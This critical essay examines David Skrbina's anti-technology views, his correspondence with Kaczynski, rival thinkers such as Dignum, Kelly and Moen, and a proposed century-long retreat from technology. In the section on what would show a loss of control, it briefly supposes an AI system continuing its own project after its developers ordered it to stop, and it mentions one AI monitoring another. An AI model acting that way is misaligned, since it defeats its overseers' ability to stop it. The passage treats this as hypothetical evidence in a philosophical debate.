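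The two claims are more consistent than Skrbina thinks. A company can fully control its own product and still expect that, if it stopped, a rival would take its place and nothing else would change. In that case, "we have no choice" means that a company acting alone has no good choice. The companies could all stop together, or governments could make them all stop.

Skrbina's own claim of inevitability is stronger than the one he mocks. He told Marshall that "we literally cannot help ourselves" and must advance technology, because the process is written into the structure of human beings. An executive who blames competitors would lose that excuse if they agreed to stop, but no agreement would remove the cause Skrbina describes. A few sentences later, he said that people still have options and can oppose this evolutionary power, at least for a while. The two statements contradict each other,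 and his practical programme depends on the second.

Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University and author of *The AI Paradox*, rejects the argument in both forms. In a podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, she complained that the public and, worse, policymakers treat AI like the weather, something they can prepare for but not change. "AI is not weather", she said. People build it, so they can build it differently or decide not to build it. A very small group makes most of these decisions, and in her view the talk of inevitability serves that group because it discourages everybody else from interfering. She also argued that each investment in AI is a deliberate choice, since investors, governments and pension funds could put the money into something else.

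Dignum is right that no law of nature compels anyone to train a model, but that does not mean anyone can stop the whole enterprise. Each company chooses to compete but cannot control whether the others do, and she described a rush towards "some kind of cliff" that everybody feels obliged to join. People outside the small group have little more control over AI's arrival than over the weather. Dignum's political answer is for international bodies to decide who benefits from the technology, though she admits that they are not keeping up with the race. Skrbina would probably agree with her about whose interests the word "inevitable" serves, since he also blames those in power for driving technology forward.

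### Kelly's technium

A person can accept much of Skrbina's description of technology and still welcome technology. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) argues that people should consider technology as a whole before they judge any single device. He calls this whole the technium and says it has tendencies of its own. Toolmakers need a saw to cut a hammer's handle and a hammer to beat a saw's blade. Mines, power stations, roads and computers likewise belong to a single system in which every part depends on others. Kelly adds that large technical systems often behave like a very primitive organism. An email network, for instance, splits a message into pieces, sends them by routes that nobody fixed in advance, and resends any piece that goes missing. So far, his argument relies only on networks and does not assume a cosmic mind.

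Kelly, who helped to found *Wired* magazine, started out closer to Skrbina's view. As a boy he thought television and cars were bossy technologies, because they got people to serve them and to acquire still more technology, such as freeways and drive-in theatres. He changed his mind in the 1980s, when he used early computer networks and saw people find ideas, options and friends they could not have found otherwise. In his book's chapter "The Unabomber Was Right", Kelly agrees with Kaczynski that technology grows as a self-reinforcing system. He rejects Kaczynski's conclusion because he judges that technology gives people more choices than it takes away.

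Kelly and Skrbina's disagreement about the present is mostly over values. Both know that antibiotics save lives and that cars reshape cities. Skrbina asked Hsu to imagine a perfect prison where nobody ever got hurt or died. The inmates would still be slaves, and he thinks modern people have accepted a similar bargain. Kelly gives great weight to the fact that people almost everywhere take up telephones, metal pots and aspirin as soon as they can get them. Skrbina gives this less weight because he believes most people see the benefits of technology and miss the harms. Whether people miss the harms is a factual question, but better information would not settle how much a wider range of options is worth to someone who cannot leave the system that provides them.

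Kelly's life shows the limits of that range. When he wrote the book, he had no smartphone, had raised three children without television, and often rode a bicycle instead of driving. He could refuse the devices, but he still lived among roads and networks that other people had chosen to build.

If machines came to pursue their own ends and used people as material, people would have fewer choices, so the result would be as bad by Kelly's standard as by Skrbina's. With AI, their disagreement therefore becomes a factual one about whether technology is heading towards that outcome. Kelly's experience of early networks is poor evidence, since those machines connected people and had no aims. Skrbina's cosmic tendency towards order is no better as evidence, because it is consistent with either future.

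### What would show a loss of control

Evidence about how people build AI would be more useful. If a company's AI models led half of its research on new models, under human supervision, and that share was rising fast, machines would be doing much of the work of improving machines, as Skrbina predicted.

But such a figure would measure labour, not control. Someone who leads a project for an employer can do most of the thinking without deciding what the project is for. The share could reach 100% while the company could still stop the work, or it could stay low even as supervisors approved work they no longer understood. The second half of Skrbina's prediction, that machines will serve their own ends, would need different evidence, such as a system that continued its own project after its developers had ordered it to stop.

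A company that paused training of its best models in the middle of a race would prove that "no choice" is not literally true. The pause would be weaker evidence that anyone can hold AI back for long, because a company that stops on its own can resume without anyone else's agreement, and its rivals may have kept going in the meantime. If it paused because a model had done something nobody had allowed, the episode would involve a failure of control as well as a recovery.

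Skrbina asked in his interview with Marshall how people could deal with the problems of advanced technology without developing more of it. One response to the problems of AI is restraint, such as not building a system or not connecting it to anything important. Another is to use one AI system to monitor a second. Ellul would have recognised this pattern of answering technology's problems with more technology. Monitoring of this kind may still be useful, but people who rely on it have not reduced their dependence on AI.

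People outside the industry can also try to refuse. AI runs on computers in large data centres, and the neighbours often object. In the Carnegie Council interview, Maloney parodied developers as saying that a huge data centre may ruin people's air and keep them awake at night, but will save Western civilisation in the end.

Skrbina told Hsu in 2019 that technology was an issue on which "you don't survey the masses", because they do not grasp what is at stake. People who object to a data centre do see some harms, though complaining about noise or dirty air is very different from judging autonomous machines. If a town turned a data centre away, that would be good evidence against the idea that people simply adapt to whatever engineers build. But it would do little to show that the public can slow AI as a whole, since the company could look for land in another town and a local decision cannot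 limit how much computing power anyone installs elsewhere.

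## Dismantling the technological system instead of reforming it

Skrbina thinks the harm comes from technology as a system and not from any one part of it, so people could stop many individual projects, such as a data centre in their town, without ending the harm. He wants people to dismantle the system slowly and without violence. Kaczynski also wanted to end it, but he accepted a sudden collapse in which a great many people would die.

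### Stone Age bodies in a modern world

The argument starts from the claim that human bodies and minds have barely changed since the Stone Age. In his introduction to *Technological Slavery*, Skrbina compares the two million years of human existence to the life of a fifty-year-old man. On that scale, people have farmed and lived in villages or cities for only three months. He imagines taking a hunter-gatherer of that age, showing him a farm for one month, a village for the next and cities for the last, and then leaving him in a suburb with a suit and a few dollars. Skrbina thinks everyone alive is as badly prepared for modern life as this man.

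Skrbina presents the remaining steps of the argument as Kaczynski's. Living in conditions so different from those in which humans evolved causes stress, and the stress will grow until people are little more than material for the system. Nobody can reform the system to avoid this, so people must end it. In 2019 Skrbina told Hsu that reform fails because most remedies, such as drugs and entertainment, adapt people to unhealthy conditions without changing them.

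Skrbina calls the logic sound, but none of the premises addresses whether ending the system would do less harm than keeping it. Even if the system does harm and nobody can reform it, people should end it only if that would do less harm. An unfamiliar environment is also not always worse, since vaccines, which prevent disease, were as unknown in the Stone Age as traffic.

Skrbina tries to show technology's damage with health figures. Some of this damage is beyond dispute, such as the 1.3 million road deaths each year. But he also counts as damage the 44% of Americans who take medication, and many of them are healthier for it. He wrote that mobile phones increase the risk of brain cancer, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no such link.

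Skrbina's claim about depression became stronger over time. In 2010 he wrote that it and similar illnesses "were rarely seen in ancient times". In 2019 he told Hsu that depression was "unknown in the ancient world" and that the Greeks had no word for it. When Hsu's co-host objected, he conceded that this was "hard to prove either way". The Greeks did have a word, *melancholia*, and a Hippocratic aphorism gives long-lasting fear or low spirits as a sign of it. The word covered more than depression does now, and nobody can say how common the condition was. Kaczynski was more careful, telling Skrbina in a November 2004 letter that he was "on shaky ground" about depression in primitive societies, and that it "may have been rare" in Greece and Rome.

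### Where Skrbina pressed Kaczynski

In the letters of 2004 and 2005, Skrbina often argued for reform. Only Kaczynski's side is in print, so Skrbina's objections appear as quotations in the replies, mixed with those of an unnamed colleague. Skrbina and the colleague proposed a "general pattern" in which a technical problem arises and society eventually finds a compromise that reduces the harm to an acceptable level. Their examples were slavery, political oppression, sanitation, and air and water pollution.

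Kaczynski answered that democracy spread because industrial democracies grew rich and won wars, and that slavery declined because it was inefficient and because armies ended it. Both changes took thousands of years, which is far too slow for present dangers. Better sanitation benefited the system as well as the public. Governments had dealt with the smoke and stinking rivers that people noticed, but had done little about mercury, pesticides and greenhouse gases. He concluded that reform generally works only where the system's interests coincide with people's.

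This rule may be impossible to refute, since Kaczynski could say after any successful reform that the system had needed it. His best example is nuclear weapons, which he called the "star exhibit". Nearly everyone can see the danger and the weapons offer no ordinary benefit, yet after sixty years he saw "almost no progress" towards eliminating them. He was right that no agreement had abolished them, but by 2005 the world's stockpile had fallen by more than half from its 1980s peak, partly through treaties. That is a large reform of a technology that armies badly wanted.

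Skrbina's colleague also said that a case for revolution must be "virtually beyond doubt". Kaczynski replied that nobody had applied that standard to the Second World War, and that people who waited for proof might face computers able to outwit any revolutionary. When Skrbina complained that he undervalued art and literature, Kaczynski told a story about a monkey that reaches into a bottle for a peanut and is caught because it will not open its fist. He meant that people who cling to the achievements of civilisation could lose those and everything else.

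Skrbina and Kaczynski disagreed on a point that bears directly on Skrbina's later programme. Skrbina wrote that people should seek "optimum levels of technology and social order". Kaczynski compared the choice to a light switch, which is either on or off. People could let the system continue or destroy it, but if they destroyed it, they could not choose the level of technology that followed. He also doubted that late medieval society could inspire a movement as the hunter-gatherer ideal had. He pointed out that pre-industrial farmers often suffered from famine, epidemics and landlords.

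### A hundred years back to 1200

Skrbina proposes a planned, gradual withdrawal from advanced technology, which he calls retrenchment. This is close to the programme Kaczynski had dismissed. Skrbina told Hsu that the withdrawal should take about a century and end with roughly the technology of the year 1200. Governments would reach a rough global consensus, perhaps through the United Nations, and each country would withdraw at a suitable pace. Countries would verify one another's progress and penalise those that did not comply.

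Skrbina picks the year 1200 as his target because he thinks a good life needs very little technology. Athens in 500 BC had only simple machines, four or five metals and farming, yet produced philosophy and high culture. But the argument from evolution does not lead to 1200, because on the scale of his fifty-year-old man, 1200 was only about a week ago, and nearly all of the three months of farms and cities came before it. When Hsu pointed out that early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than hunter-gatherers, Skrbina accepted that his target might not go back far enough.

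Skrbina did not tell Hsu how many people such a world could feed. By his own figures, the world had about 400 million people in 1200 and nearly 8 billion in 2019. The population would have to shrink by about 3% a year to return to the earlier number in a century. Better crops might feed several times as many people as medieval farming did, and low birth rates could bring the total down without killing anyone. But governments would then have to manage births as well as machines. In 2004 Skrbina had suggested reducing the population as an "ancillary approach". Kaczynski told him that even the Chinese government had had little success with this, and that a movement whose members had no children would leave the future to its opponents' children.

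Skrbina does not expect governments to begin dismantling the technological system without a shock. He told Hsu that it would probably take a "minor catastrophe". He hoped it would not be too horrible, but then spoke of hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. People would also have to blame the technology rather than the terrorist or the germ. Kaczynski had described the same difficulty in 2004, writing that if a virus escaped from a laboratory and killed a third of the industrialised world, people would blame the laboratory and pass stricter laws.

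Covid-19 killed millions within three years of the interview. It was an imperfect test of whether a technological catastrophe would turn people against technology, because scientists dispute whether the virus came from a lab. But most governments responded with new vaccines and most offices with video calls. A catastrophe can just as easily increase people's reliance on technology.

Kaczynski's alternative is much harsher. He wrote in the foreword to *Technological Slavery* that "a lesser disaster now will avert a greater one later", and he wanted a committed minority to prepare for a crisis and then bring the whole system down. He accepted that countless innocent people would suffer and die. Skrbina proposes a gradual plan to try to avoid those deaths.

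### Can a determinist plan a retreat?

If technology develops by its own rules, a determinist who wants to dismantle it has to explain how people can reverse a process they cannot steer. One possible answer is that people can reverse technology's progress even if they cannot direct it, because breaking something is easier than directing it. Kaczynski held a version of this view. He told Skrbina that, apart from modest reforms, he knew of only three ways in which people's intentions for a whole society succeed: able administrators can prolong an existing order, an order can spread to new territory, and revolutionaries can break an order down, though nobody can design the society that follows.

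This answer works for Kaczynski, who wanted only the breakdown, but not for Skrbina, who proposes a retreat over a century. That retreat would need more steering than almost anything governments have tried. Governments would have to decide which machines to give up first, keep supplying food and medicine while the industries behind them closed, and hold to the plan through several generations of politicians.

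Skrbina could rely instead on his milder view that technology is only semi-autonomous, but that view leaves room for reform as well. A treaty under which governments inspect one another and give up technologies step by step is itself a reform, and a far larger one than those he expects to fail. He can say that ordinary reforms leave the source of the trouble in place, while retrenchment removes it. That may be a reason to prefer retrenchment, but it doesn't show that people could carry it out. In his conversation with Hsu, Skrbina modeled the process on nuclear disarmament, which Kaczynski had used as his main proof that reform fails.

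### Weighing modern life against the past

Hsu's co-host raised the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that people now live longer and are less likely to die by violence. Skrbina replied that total death and suffering must have grown because the world has so many more people. By the same reasoning, total happiness has grown too. Hsu pointed out that Pinker compares rates, and that a person's chance of being killed by a neighbour was much higher a thousand years ago. Skrbina then compared modern life to his perfect prison and said that the risk of global catastrophe made the bargain "a complete loss" regardless of the short-term figures.

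The reply about catastrophe is the stronger one, because a low chance of dying by violence would not make up for a large enough chance that everybody dies. But the case then depends on how large the danger is and whether narrower measures could reduce it, and Skrbina estimated neither.

Hsu also asked about the child who would die of whooping cough at five. Skrbina said it "remains to be seen" whether retrenchment would bring a net gain, and that the burden of proof lay with the defenders of technology. Kaczynski had at least tried to estimate how long pre-industrial adults lived. He assumed that life expectancy was 34 and that half of all children died before the age of eight, at three on average. The survivors would then have lived to about 65. He mixed Swedish and French figures and called the result crude. He was right that a low average does not mean most adults died young, but under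 his assumptions parents could still expect to lose half their children.

The co-host also objected that few people would choose to live a thousand years ago. Skrbina answered that most people do not connect their troubles with technology, so polls cannot settle the matter. Yet in both 2010 and 2015 he cited a survey that classed 51% of North Americans as "technological pessimists". He can argue that the public is mistaken, but he should not then count its opinion only when it agrees with him. The co-host offered better evidence for Skrbina's side. Many colonial children captured by Native Americans did not want to go home after a year or so, while Native Americans captured by colonists usually did. These people had tried both ways of life, though neither was modern.

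In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen thinks Kaczynski goes wrong in deciding what counts as a harm. Kaczynski lists the damage that technology does but leaves out fertilisers, antibiotics, vaccines and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He admits that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says such a man could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why modern people cannot be stoical about their own problems. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas technology's harms are imposed. That difference matters for assigning blame, but Moen objects that it is irrelevant to which life is better.

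Kaczynski even discounts people's freedom to leave for the wilderness, as he did himself, because society has given them the opportunity. By such standards, Moen argues, industrial society fails whatever it offers, and any ruined world without technology is better than any future with it. Moen finds the problem in these ethical standards, which Kaczynski neither states openly nor defends.

Moen worked from the manifesto and Kaczynski's later book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), and left out *Technological Slavery*. In the letters, Kaczynski is more open about his values. He says that any verdict on modern life depends on value judgements, and he would choose a hard, independent life over that of a well-kept pet. But he also told Skrbina that if he had grown up with plenty of freedom and too little food or warmth, he might have traded away some of that freedom. This supports Moen's argument,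 since it suggests that Kaczynski values freedom so highly partly because he happened to lack it.

Moen criticizes Kaczynski but agrees that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a technology, and that rivalry pushes groups to use new technologies before anyone can regulate them. He notes that two defenders of human enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, have similar fears. They recommend research on catastrophic risks, stronger institutions and more international cooperation, which Moen finds far more promising than revolution. He also asks why there should be only two possible futures, extinction or a comfortable servitude like that in *Brave New World*, when Kaczynski himself says that no society can predict its own development.

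Moen says that Skrbina does not endorse Kaczynski's calls for violence, and part of the criticism does not apply to Skrbina's gentler plan. But Skrbina also applies the double standard, treating the evils of a simple society as accidental and those of a modern one as inherent. When Hsu said that Athenian culture rested on slavery, Skrbina called slavery "an incidental product of that time" and added that many people today are wage slaves.

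### Rivals, enforcement and rediscovery

Hsu thought any country that gave up technology on its own was "probably done for". Skrbina agreed that the withdrawal had to be global, and suggested that countries that moved early could protect themselves with trade barriers. He also expected countries that pressed ahead with technology to suffer disasters. But trade barriers would not protect a country from invasion, and its rivals' disasters might come too late to save it if it had already disarmed.

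Enforcement is a related problem. Hsu imagined a world that had given up its satellites and could no longer see North Korea building missiles. Skrbina answered that countries could step back together and verify each stage, as they do with nuclear weapons. This could work for the early stages, but inspectors on both sides of an arms treaty keep their satellites, laboratories and aircraft. Under retrenchment they would eventually have to give these up, and the last country to do so would have an enormous advantage. Moen makes a similar point about Kaczynski's revolution, which would have to shut down industry in every country at once.

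Even after a completed withdrawal, some people would remember how machines worked. Skrbina told Hsu that they could not rebuild industry because the surface deposits of coal and oil were gone. He added that within a few decades fossil fuels would take more energy to extract than they returned. The easiest deposits have gone, but companies still dig coal from open pits in Wyoming, Germany and Australia. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated in *Nature Energy* in 2019 that fossil fuels returned about six units of energy, in usable forms such as petrol and electricity, for each unit used to obtain it. They found that the ratio was falling but still well above the break-even point of one.

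If Skrbina were right about fuel, industrial society would run short less than halfway through his century of retreat, and no treaty would be needed to end it. If he is wrong, a successful retreat would leave plenty of coal for anyone who wanted to rebuild. Hsu expected that a society without technology would have to forbid innovation and perhaps use violence to stop it. Skrbina allowed this was conceivable, but said rebuilding would take centuries and the people of that time would have to decide.

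### Violence

Skrbina has said repeatedly that he does not condone Kaczynski's bombings, and his own programme is non-violent. He has also made the much less defensible claim, in an exchange with Hsu, that Kaczynski "never advocates violence, ever" in any of his writings.

The manifesto gives him some support. In the text reproduced in The Washington Post's *Unabomber Special Report*, Kaczynski calls for a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society" and leaves open whether it will involve violence. But he also writes that revolutionaries should destroy factories and burn technical books, and he defends killing people to get the manifesto's message noticed. The New York Times reported in 1995 that he had promised to stop the killing, "though not necessarily the property damage", if newspapers published the text.

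Kaczynski's other writings are less ambiguous. In September 2004 he told Skrbina that illegal action would be "indispensable" and that a movement needed a separate underground branch, which he would not discuss because the prison read his mail. In January 2005 he wrote that he had never said, and did not believe, that a revolutionary movement "must be peaceful and nonviolent". He said he had avoided the subject only so that the authorities would have no excuse to cut off the correspondence. According to Moen, Kaczynski offered Islamic suicide bombers and Russian assassins as inspiration in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, three years before Skrbina spoke to Hsu. Skrbina was wrong to say "never", though he could fairly have said that Kaczynski's published work contains few direct instructions to hurt anyone.

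Hsu then asked whether someone who fully accepted Kaczynski's thesis could still condemn the killings. Skrbina granted that if the danger were imminent and there were no other solution, "you could construct an ethical argument" for such acts. He said most reasonable thinkers believed there was still time, but the argument could grow stronger as catastrophe approached. He added that neither he nor Kaczynski had made the utilitarian case for letting some die to save many more. But Kaczynski came very close to it in "Morality and Revolution", an essay in the book that Skrbina introduced. He compared a revolution with the Second World War, and said people had to choose whether "injustice and cruelty" were worth committing to prevent something worse.

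A utilitarian does not have to accept the conclusion Hsu was testing. The standard example, in which ten deaths save a hundred people, assumes that the killing works. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and won him readers, but they did not slow technology. A person who expects a catastrophe still needs good evidence that a particular killing would help prevent it.

In his 2015 reply to the journalists Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin, Skrbina came closer to excusing the bombings. He compared them with an American helicopter attack near Jalalabad in October 2013 that killed five people. NATO first reported no civilian casualties, while local officials said that all five were civilians and three were children. Skrbina asked why people accept killing by an institution but not by an individual. The question is fair, and a consistent answer would condemn both. Instead, he called the Afghan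 deaths pointless and said that Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", had forced the problem of technology into public view. He concluded that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won", but the bombings had appalled people for years before anyone had read the manifesto.

Much of the rest of the reply is about scholarship. Skrbina reasonably complained that the two journalists dwelt on Kaczynski's personality, hardly described his argument and never named his book. He also faulted them for writing that Kaczynski disagreed with Ellul about whether violence works, since Ellul had justified violence in some situations. But the journalists were right about this disagreement. In January 2005, after Skrbina sent him an essay by Ellul, Kaczynski wrote back that Ellul was wrong to call violence an ineffective tactic.
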